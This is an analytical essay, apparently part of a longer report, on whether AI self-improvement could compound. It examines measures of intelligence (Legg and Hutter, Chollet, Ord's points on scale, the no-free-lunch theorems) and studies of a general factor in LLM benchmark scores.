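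Whether AlphaEvolve counts as self-improvement depends on what is included in the system. The Gemini model alone did not improve itself, because engineers chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and put the results to use. Google as a whole did improve itself, since its staff and model together made Gemini's training faster. A still larger system would be the whole industry, including the companies that make the chips and supply the training tasks.

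Even research on self-improvement sometimes improves something other than the system doing the work. Chen and colleagues found that 58% of the studies changed the system running the loop, for example by updating its weights or harness. Another 28% changed a component that the system used, and 14% improved something separate.

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. This is a good objection to a model that trains only on its own writing and is the only judge of that writing, but it is weaker against a company's pipeline, which can bring in test results, measurements and new data. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), the trouble comes from losing an independent signal of correctness, not from removing people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had no human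 games to learn from, but the rules of Go still determined who had won.

People still supply some of that signal. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, and the researchers behind those papers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments but didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

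The boundary also affects who gains. If most of the loop runs inside one company, its improvements stay there until somebody copies them, whereas competitors can buy or download many of the improvements that come through suppliers and public code. Sunehag reports that developers and coding agents recorded 7.38 billion changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Developers train models on some of this code, so AI-assisted work at one company can help improve its rivals' next models.

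### When one improvement makes the next easier

A better system doesn't always make the next improvement easier. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's early definition of recursive self-improvement required a system to expand its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Sunehag defines this idea precisely as *positive recursive gain*.

Let W(r, q) be the least work that a system r needs to produce a successor that is better than r by an amount q. If system r₀ helped to produce system r₁, there is positive recursive gain when

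W(r₁, q) < W(r₀, q)

or when r₁ can make a larger improvement than r₀ could with the same work and information. Each system has to improve on itself, so reaching a fixed target more easily isn't enough. Sunehag counts the process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a chain of systems.

Suppose a system scoring 50 on some measure needs 100 chip-hours to produce one that scores 55. If the new system needs 80 chip-hours to produce one that scores 60, and a 5-point gain represents the same improvement at both levels, there is positive recursive gain. If it needs 130 chip-hours, there is none, even though the score is still rising.

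Progress could speed up even if each improvement takes more work than the last, because the developer may add chips. Suppose the first improvement takes 10 hours on ten chips. If the second needs 30% more work but runs on a hundred chips, it takes only 1.3 hours. A company whose models improve faster every year may therefore be getting positive recursive gain, or it may just be buying more chips.

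The trend also depends on whether we count human or machine work. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 researcher-hours and 10,000 chip-hours, and the next takes 500 and 40,000. A company with ten researchers and a thousand chips would need at least 100 hours for the first and 50 for the second, assuming people and chips can work at the same time. If human work keeps halving and machine work keeps quadrupling, the third improvement will take 250 researcher-hours and 160,000 chip-hours. The chips alone will need 160 hours, so progress will be slower than it was at the start.

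MetaRSI provides more evidence that a system can become a better improver. In one of the few fair tests that Chen and colleagues found, its original improver added 4.9 points and its updated one added 7.2. But Sunehag's criterion requires each system to improve on itself, and a better system may have only harder improvements left. An improver that gains 50% more from the same starting point would still fall short of the criterion if the next improvement were twice as hard.

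## Whether intelligence has a single order to climb

Sunehag's criterion for positive recursive gain compares how much work it takes to improve each system by the same amount. Applying it requires knowing whether one system is better than another, and by how much. This is easy for a kernel, which only has to give the right answer faster, but hard for a system that does many kinds of tasks.

### Hanson's betterness explosion

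In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is one thing that a system could keep increasing. He makes the case with a parody in which someone discovers the basics of a grand theory of betterness and uses it to improve their health, wealth and work habits, and the theory itself. After several rounds, this person is so much better at business, elections and war that they could take over the world, so it seems very important that they be nice.

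The story sounds silly because "better" mostly describes what people want, so there is little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is almost as loose. When people call a machine or a company intelligent, they mainly mean that it has many useful mental capabilities, not one capability called intelligence. Making it broadly smarter means improving many of those capabilities, and there is generally no quick way to do that.

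He allows one exception. If a drug leaves someone barely able to think, stopping the drug improves many of their abilities at once. Otherwise, he argues, theories that improve capabilities tend to cover a narrow range. He says people should want clearer signs of a general theory of intelligence before they worry much about one, though he doesn't say such a theory is impossible.

One reply is that different skills can share a mechanism, even if a better cup of tea and a better planet have nothing useful in common. Proving a theorem and debugging a program both require keeping track of many facts and noticing when a step doesn't follow, so improving either ability would help with both tasks. A self-improving system can find such improvements without a theory. The hyperagents, for example, learned through trial and error to keep records of earlier attempts.

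Hanson's exception may also be broader than it looks. A model that loses track of its work after an hour is a little like the drugged person, and fixing its memory could make it better at law, chemistry and programming together. But a developer can remove each such limit only once, so these broad gains would stop unless new limits kept turning up.

The exploratory essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two ways general intelligence might work. If it is *compact*, one kind of algorithm deals efficiently with most real problems, and getting better at prediction in one field helps in many others. If it is an *ensemble*, it consists of many narrow problem-solvers and a way of choosing, building and combining them. Progress would then be much slower, because the system would have to learn most fields separately.

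The human brain provides evidence of both specialised and flexible machinery. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and in a much rarer condition people can recognise faces but not objects. This suggests that even these two kinds of seeing use separate machinery. But in people born blind, the visual part of the brain takes on other work, such as reading braille, so at least some of the machinery is flexible.

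Hanson's argument is strongest if intelligence is an ensemble. Even then, the part that builds new problem-solvers would be useful in every field, and a system might improve that part first. This would be a version of Chalmers's indirect route, in which a good designer produces the specialists. So the parody is a good reason to ask for evidence of shared mechanisms, but it doesn't show that there are none.

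### Two ways to rank three systems

Even if some improvements help with many skills, two systems can be hard to rank. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three imaginary systems solve in three fields, along with two averages. The first average weights the fields equally, and the second weights mathematics at 0.5, coding at 0.3 and laboratory planning at 0.2.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Laboratory planning | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
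|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 40 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| Q | 60 | 65 | 80 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| R | 55 | 60 | 35 | 50.0 | 52.5 |

R is worse than P and Q at everything, so it comes last whatever the weights are. The order of P and Q depends on the weights. If mathematics and coding count equally, P leads when laboratory planning has less than about 30% of the weight, and Q leads when it has more.

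One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Dominance gives a *partial order*, which can leave some pairs unranked. For example, systems P and Q might both dominate R while neither dominates the other. A *total order* ranks every pair. When people talk about "more intelligent" systems, they assume a general ordering of this second kind, with ties allowed.

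A weighted average turns the partial order into a total one, but different weights can produce different total orders. It is hard to find a reason for everyone to accept the same weights.

Adding tasks makes dominance rarer. If two systems are equally likely to win each task, and the results are independent, the chance that one system wins every task is 25% with three tasks but only about 0.2% with ten. Dominance is more common than this in practice because systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

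### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed a set of weights that doesn't depend on anyone's job or interests. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this definition as a formula.

An *environment* here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the games. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Chess, a chemistry experiment and a day at the stock market can also be environments.

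The *universal intelligence* of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
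- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Complexity in this sense depends on pattern rather than size. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself.

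Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score. Earning half the available reward in an environment with a 3-bit description adds 1/8 × 0.5, or 0.0625, to the score. That is 64 times as much as a perfect result adds in an environment with a 10-bit description, which is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

This makes specialised systems score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get almost the maximum reward in chess. But the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. That learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

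The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests reward people for choosing the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter's weights, on average, reward agents for the same choice.

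The best possible agent by this measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents can beat it in some environments, but none has a higher weighted average. No program can calculate K in general, so no computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate the exact score of P or Q.

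Some critics object to the formula's weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Critics can accept the arithmetic and still deny that a simpler environment deserves more weight, just as someone who runs a laboratory might deny that mathematics deserves half the weight.

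Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use the measure to support the idea of a continuum from human-level AI to the theoretical limit, though they say they don't mean it literally. They also suggest restricting the measure to tasks of interest to humans now and in the future. That would probably make the scores more useful, but it would bring back the problem of deciding which tasks count.

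### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The formula also depends on the choice of *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because program length varies from one machine to another. Choosing a machine is like choosing a programming language. Chess has almost no weight if its rules take 1,000 bits to describe in that language, but it has a weight of 1/32 if the language has a built-in 5-bit command for chess. With that built-in command, Deep Blue might outscore the simple learner.

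Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters little. A program on one machine can simulate another, so switching adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so if the simulator takes 20 bits, switching machines can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much difference this can make. Their construction is simple:

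1. Take any version of AIXI and find its first action, which might be pressing the left of two buttons.
2. Define an environment that gives no reward ever again after a left press, and full reward forever after a right press.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by pressing the right button scores at least 0.999.

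AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible when measured with its own reference machine, but close to the least intelligent when measured with the new one. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

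The problem comes from acting rather than predicting. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that switching machines changes the number of mistakes in predicting a sequence by at most a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the correct answer whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if it starts out assuming that the right button leads to disaster, it may never press that button and never find out that the assumption was wrong.

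Researchers have looked for a natural reference machine to settle the question. One attempt in 2010 was to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can simulate on some trusted machine, but somebody then has to choose the trusted machine.

Leike and Hutter's examples are contrived, and measures based on ordinary programming languages might well all rank AIXI as more intelligent than an agent that does nothing. The theorem is a much more serious problem for close comparisons. A modest change in three weights reversed the ranking of P and Q, so a measure whose weights can change by a factor of a million will not settle which is better.

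Dominance also fails when the set of environments is this large. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one action forever and punishes the other. R therefore no longer ranks below P, even though it was worse in all three fields. A smaller set of realistic tasks would put P above R again, so including every possible task makes agents harder to compare.

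### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem in 2017 as evidence against general intelligence, and Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns. That reply works because the theorem shows only that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no patterns to exploit.

The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, is about search. Let X be a finite set of possible solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A function f gives each solution a score. A search algorithm tries solutions one at a time, never repeats one, and knows only the scores it has already seen. Any measure of its performance may depend only on the scores it finds. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the result as follows. For any two algorithms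 a and b, any number of tries m, any performance measure and any performance level k,

number of functions on which a achieves k after m tries = number of functions on which b achieves k after m tries

where the count covers every possible function from X to Y.

For example, three boxes that each either contain a prize or are empty have eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes they open and even if they use the first result to choose the second box. Their strategy makes no difference because, when every arrangement counts equally, seeing inside one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

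Now suppose that exactly two of the three boxes contain prizes, always next to each other. The prizes must then be in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 2 and 3. Opening box 2 first always finds a prize, while opening box 1 first finds one only half the time. This small amount of structure is enough to make one strategy better than the other.

A sharper version of the theorem covers sets in which every function is equally likely. All algorithms perform equally well on such a set if and only if it is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the scores among the solutions always produces another function in the set. The set of two arrangements with adjacent prizes is not closed, because shuffling can put the prizes in boxes 1 and 3.

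Sets of arrangements that are closed under permutation are rare. Using Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed with three boxes, and about one in 10³⁰⁵ with ten boxes. Igel and Toussaint also show that realistic restrictions, such as a limit on how sharply scores change between neighbouring solutions, break this condition. For example, most drugs that differ by one atom have related effects, so a chemist can use the results from one drug to choose the next.

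The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that is good at nearly everything people care about. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

But showing that the world has structure doesn't show which system is best at exploiting it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the theorem is not a claim that all problems are equally likely in reality. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, so a researcher who claims that one algorithm is better has to assume something about those problems. Wolpert objects that attempts to refute the theorem with Kolmogorov complexity also rely on such an assumption, since they assume that simple problems are more likely and then find that some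 algorithms are better.

The point also applies to acceptance tests, in which developers usually keep the version of a system that does best on tasks it has not seen. Wolpert notes that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the version that does worst would work just as well. Developers keep the best one because they expect success on unseen tasks to predict success on later ones. That expectation is reasonable when the later tasks resemble the test, but much less so when a system that improved at coding is then used to negotiate a treaty.

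### Chollet's measure of learning

All of these comparisons measure how well a system performs, regardless of what that performance required. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that performance measures skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how different the new tasks are from those it has seen before.

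*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this roughly as a ratio:

intelligence = speed of acquiring skill ÷ (experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed)

Two systems might each learn to solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle, one after practising on 10,000 puzzles and the other after 50. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Dividing skill by the number of practice puzzles, a crude version of his measure, makes it 200 times more intelligent.

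Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often relies on enormous amounts of practice, so a company could use it to reach superhuman skill in one field after another without its systems learning any more efficiently. By Chollet's measure, there would be no intelligence explosion, even if the systems took over most of the economy.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is only efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Anyone worried about the effects of AI has another reason to doubt that the two are the same, because a system that can break into a bank after a billion practice attempts is as dangerous to the bank as one that learned how in an afternoon.

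Learning efficiency matters more in fields such as war and medicine, where chances to practise are scarce. Chollet's measure may therefore better indicate how widely a system's abilities could spread than how powerful it already is.

Chollet's measure doesn't provide a general ordering either, because it is tied to a range of tasks. Chollet recommends comparing general AI with humans, using similar starting knowledge, but somebody still has to choose the range. One system may learn languages quickly and another may learn physics quickly, and as Ord points out, a single ranking would again require deciding how much weight to give each ability.

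### Rank and scale

Even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it would not show how far apart the systems were. Ord treats this as a separate and less widely recognised problem, because a growth curve requires numerical values rather than just an order.

In Thorstad's chess example, the same games show linear progress in Elo ratings and exponential progress in the odds of winning. The model behind Elo gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of strength. Neither scale is wrong, and Ord thinks there may be no fact about which is more natural.

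Changing the scale can change the ranking on an average of several tests, though never on a single test. With equal weights, Q beat P by 68.3 to 66.7. If each percentage is converted into the odds of solving a task, so that 90% becomes 9 and 80% becomes 4, P wins with an average of 4.0 against about 2.5 for Q. The weights and results are the same, but the odds scale makes the step from 80% to 90% much larger than the step from 60% to 70%.

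Some statements about growth don't depend on the scale. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar in this sense. Ord calls growth *singular* if it passes every finite number within a finite time. If one measure grows this way, so does any similar measure. For example, suppose that a measure of capability equals 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99 years, and would pass every finite number before the end of year 10. Its logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3 at those times and would also pass every finite number before the end of year 10.

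Different measures of intelligence can give different answers about whether a slower kind of explosion is happening. A quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not. Unless there is some reason to prefer the measure used, the claim that a machine's intelligence is growing "faster than exponential" is therefore partly a claim about that measure.

Singular growth need not be dramatic either. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If its error rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% of tasks, the average number of tasks per error rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it becomes infinite if the errors stop. But never getting a sum wrong does not make a pocket calculator infinitely intelligent. Over the same improvement, the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, only goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

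Ord applies the same reasoning to METR's *time horizon*, which rates an AI system by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

A narrow measure can also go to infinity while a broader one levels off. Ord gives the example of computing efficiency. Even if it were unlimited, present systems might still fail in fields where no program can judge the quality of an answer.

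### What an explosion needs

A self-improvement loop requires each system to be better than the last at improving AI, which can be tested directly, without a total order of intelligence. Suppose two systems, P and Q, each have to cut the cost of training a certain model by 10%, using the same chips and starting code. If P takes twelve days and Q takes nine, Q is the better AI researcher for that job, however much weight other skills, such as writing poetry, should have in a measure of intelligence.

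Even here, P might be faster at rewriting kernels and Q at choosing training data. But a company can compare them by the models they eventually produce, and it can use both. The loop can then continue even if no one can say which is more intelligent.

Power also depends on particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, making money, persuading people and designing weapons, and their importance varies with the situation. A system that excelled at a few of these could gain a dangerous lead while remaining worse than its rivals at most other things.

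Hanson's parody therefore works against anyone who assumes that getting better at AI research means getting better at everything. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion with rapid gains only in AI research and a few abilities that bring power doesn't need a grand theory of betterness, so the parody doesn't refute their view.

A single decisive explosion requires more, since its gains must reach nearly all domains together. But it doesn't require agreement on exact weights, because a system that beats its rivals at almost every task will come first under almost any weights. Suppose P improves to 95 in mathematics, 90 in coding and 75 in laboratory planning, while Q's scores stay the same. P still doesn't dominate Q, which scores 80 in laboratory planning. But if mathematics and coding count equally, Q now comes first only if laboratory planning gets more than about 86% of the weight,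 which a laboratory might reasonably give it.

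## Whether AI models differ along one main dimension

P and Q were hard to rank because each was better at something. If real AI models that are better at mathematics are nearly always better at law and coding too, most choices of weights will rank them in the same order. Researchers can check whether this is true by comparing the scores of many models on many tests.

### Spearman's general factor

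The method comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Spearman proposed that a *general factor*, which he called g, explained this pattern. In statistics, a general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

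One way to look for it is to calculate the *first principal component*. A researcher rescales the tests so that their scores vary equally, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left. If there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

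(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

If each pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.5, the main dimension explains 54% of the variance in scores. With three tests at the same correlation, it explains 67%, and with three unrelated tests it would still explain 33%, so a large share means less when there are few tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share for humans is usually 40% to 60%.

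A large first component summarises the scores, but it doesn't show what caused them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate simply because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose each mind has 100 unrelated small skills and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, as in humans. But these minds have no general ability, and improving one small skill would slightly raise the scores on about half the tests and wouldn't affect the rest.

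Psychologists still disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes people to differ along one main dimension. For AI, this is much the same question as whether general intelligence is one compact ability or a collection of specialised ones. The answer affects how widely self-improvement would spread across an AI's abilities.

### Tests of AI models

Ilić and Gignac applied this approach to language models. In March 2024 they collected scores from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates, which cut the sample from 3,862 models to 591, and chose twelve tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history, law, health and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, more than is usual in humans.

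Part of the difference comes from the tests. AI models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds of questions and give very consistent scores. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human intelligence test. None covered spatial ability, and the two history tests had a correlation of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. They had also expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but that statistical model failed. The 65.6% figure comes from a simpler model they arrived at after exploring the data.

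Later studies used other models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed how thousands of open models performed on reasoning puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard that includes the leading commercial models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative work, including storytelling.

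| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. Kearns's figure also leaves out variation specific to each test, which makes the share larger. Zhu began with 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

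Even so, the studies agree that one dimension is much larger than any other. They differ on how many of the smaller ones are real. A common check, *parallel analysis*, keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variation than random data of the same size would usually produce. In Zhu's study, one dimension passed. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), up to three passed, and the first accounted for almost 70% of the variation.

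The factor is general only across the kinds of work the tests cover. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles. Scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the result suggests that a few more tests of vision could make the main dimension look smaller. Tests of negotiating or running a clinical trial might do the same, but they are expensive and leaderboards rarely include them.

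Zhu's analysis also included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks. This excluded AlphaFold and AlphaGo Zero, which can't attempt most of the tests. These studies therefore show that general-purpose models differ mainly along one dimension, but they don't establish this for AI systems in general. The results could be the same even if there were many excellent specialised systems, as long as none of them appeared on the leaderboards.

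### Newer and larger models do better on most tests

A general factor can appear simply because models improve over time. Suppose that four models from 2023 take a mathematics test and a law test, and their scores are 20 and 20, 20 and 40, 40 and 20, and 40 and 40. Four models from 2026 show the same pattern, but with 70 and 90 in place of 20 and 40. The correlation between the two tests is zero within each year, but across all eight models it is 0.86, and the first principal component accounts for 93% of the variation.

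Real leaderboards also mix old and new models. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 among the benchmarks it tracks. The correlation was almost as high between different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as within them (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

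Zhu found that models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered the largest factor's share of the shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Krakauer made a similar correction to a smaller sample, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

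Size has a similar effect. Larger models, with more weights, tend to score higher on most tests, although Ilić and Gignac found the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion weights. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

That conclusion goes too far. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in Kearns's main factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in humans. His preferred analysis, which includes size, replaces the dominant factor with two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%. But the split is almost the same without size, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore split because Kearns had converted the scores to a different scale, which allows for guessing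 and stretches differences near the top and bottom.

Even after correcting for age and size, models' scores on different tests can rise together for other reasons. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and a model trained on more of it has probably been trained on both more chemistry and more case law. Developers also know which benchmarks customers compare, so a company with a large budget can pay for improvements on all of them. Two models of the same size released in the same month may differ on every test because one company spent more on improving all of these skills.

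Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 open models in *AI Cartography* and point out that many are modified copies of a few originals. Thousands of such models provide much less evidence than the same number of independent designs would.

### Whether the main dimension is shrinking

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. He divided their history into periods and measured the first component in each, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The component accounted for 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following six months, and 64% after the arrival of the first *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

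The last figure comes from only four models, too few for any statistical test on four benchmarks. One unusual model could have produced most of the fall. Krakauer has a better comparison, which uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the first two periods. The share fell from 92% to 77% between them. But both periods ended before reasoning models arrived, so those models can't have caused this fall.

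The first component's share can also fall without any specialisation. By 2024 the best models had close to full marks on some older benchmarks, and when nearly all models score between 90% and 95%, small chance differences decide their ranking. Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the share, since its first component still accounted for 79.4% long after reasoning models had become common. However, the sample pools models of different ages, which pushes the figure up.

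Krakauer also looks for trade-offs between abilities. After removing the first component, which represents the general factor, from the scores on five benchmarks, he found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the calculation almost guarantees negative correlations. Removing the first component here is close to subtracting each model's average score, which leaves five scores that add up to about zero, so a model with positive scores on some tests must have negative scores on others. If the five scores added up to exactly zero and varied equally, their average correlation would be −0.25, whether or not there was any trade-off.

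Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests that some abilities are more closely related than others, as in human intelligence tests.

Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence of a trade-off. They separated a general factor, which rose steadily with model size, from a smaller factor for each benchmark. Models set up to follow instructions in conversation did much better on the factor for instruction-following, but worse on the one for "soft reasoning" (puzzles told as stories). The researchers did not train the models themselves, so other differences between the models may explain the result.

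### Putting every model on one scale

Epoch AI considers the main dimension important enough to publish a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which can compare models that never took the same test. If model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both, B's results show how much harder the second test is, so the method can put A and C on the same scale.

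The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, one with 2.5 should score 73%, and one with 3 should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which in this case were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

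Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture everything a model can do, but they find it useful. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. It also closely tracked METR's time horizon.

The index has the same problem of scale that Ord described. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the statistical model. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A system that outdid every mathematician but could do little else might score very low, so the index would be a poor way to detect a series of specialised systems.

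Some of its prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main dimension, the first principal component, explained about half of the variation across a wide collection of benchmarks. The second component, drawn from the remaining variation, was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

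To test whether the smaller dimensions are useful, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first with a plain average and then with three factors. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. This small advantage was statistically reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the average did better. An average score therefore gives someone choosing a model most of the available information, though the separate scores are still worth checking for a buyer with an unusual need.

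### Why a correlation doesn't show that gains spread

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, but developers pay for all of that work because customers want all the abilities. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

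The correlations between scores across AI models show that developers have raised many abilities together, but not that raising one ability raises the others. Similarly, schools with more money tend to have both better laboratories and better sports grounds, but building a laboratory doesn't improve the sports ground.

Whether self-improving AI would advance in many fields at once depends on why past models improved at coding and law together. The reason might be that companies worked on both. In that case, if a self-improvement loop accepted changes based only on coding tests, its legal ability would lag behind its coding ability.

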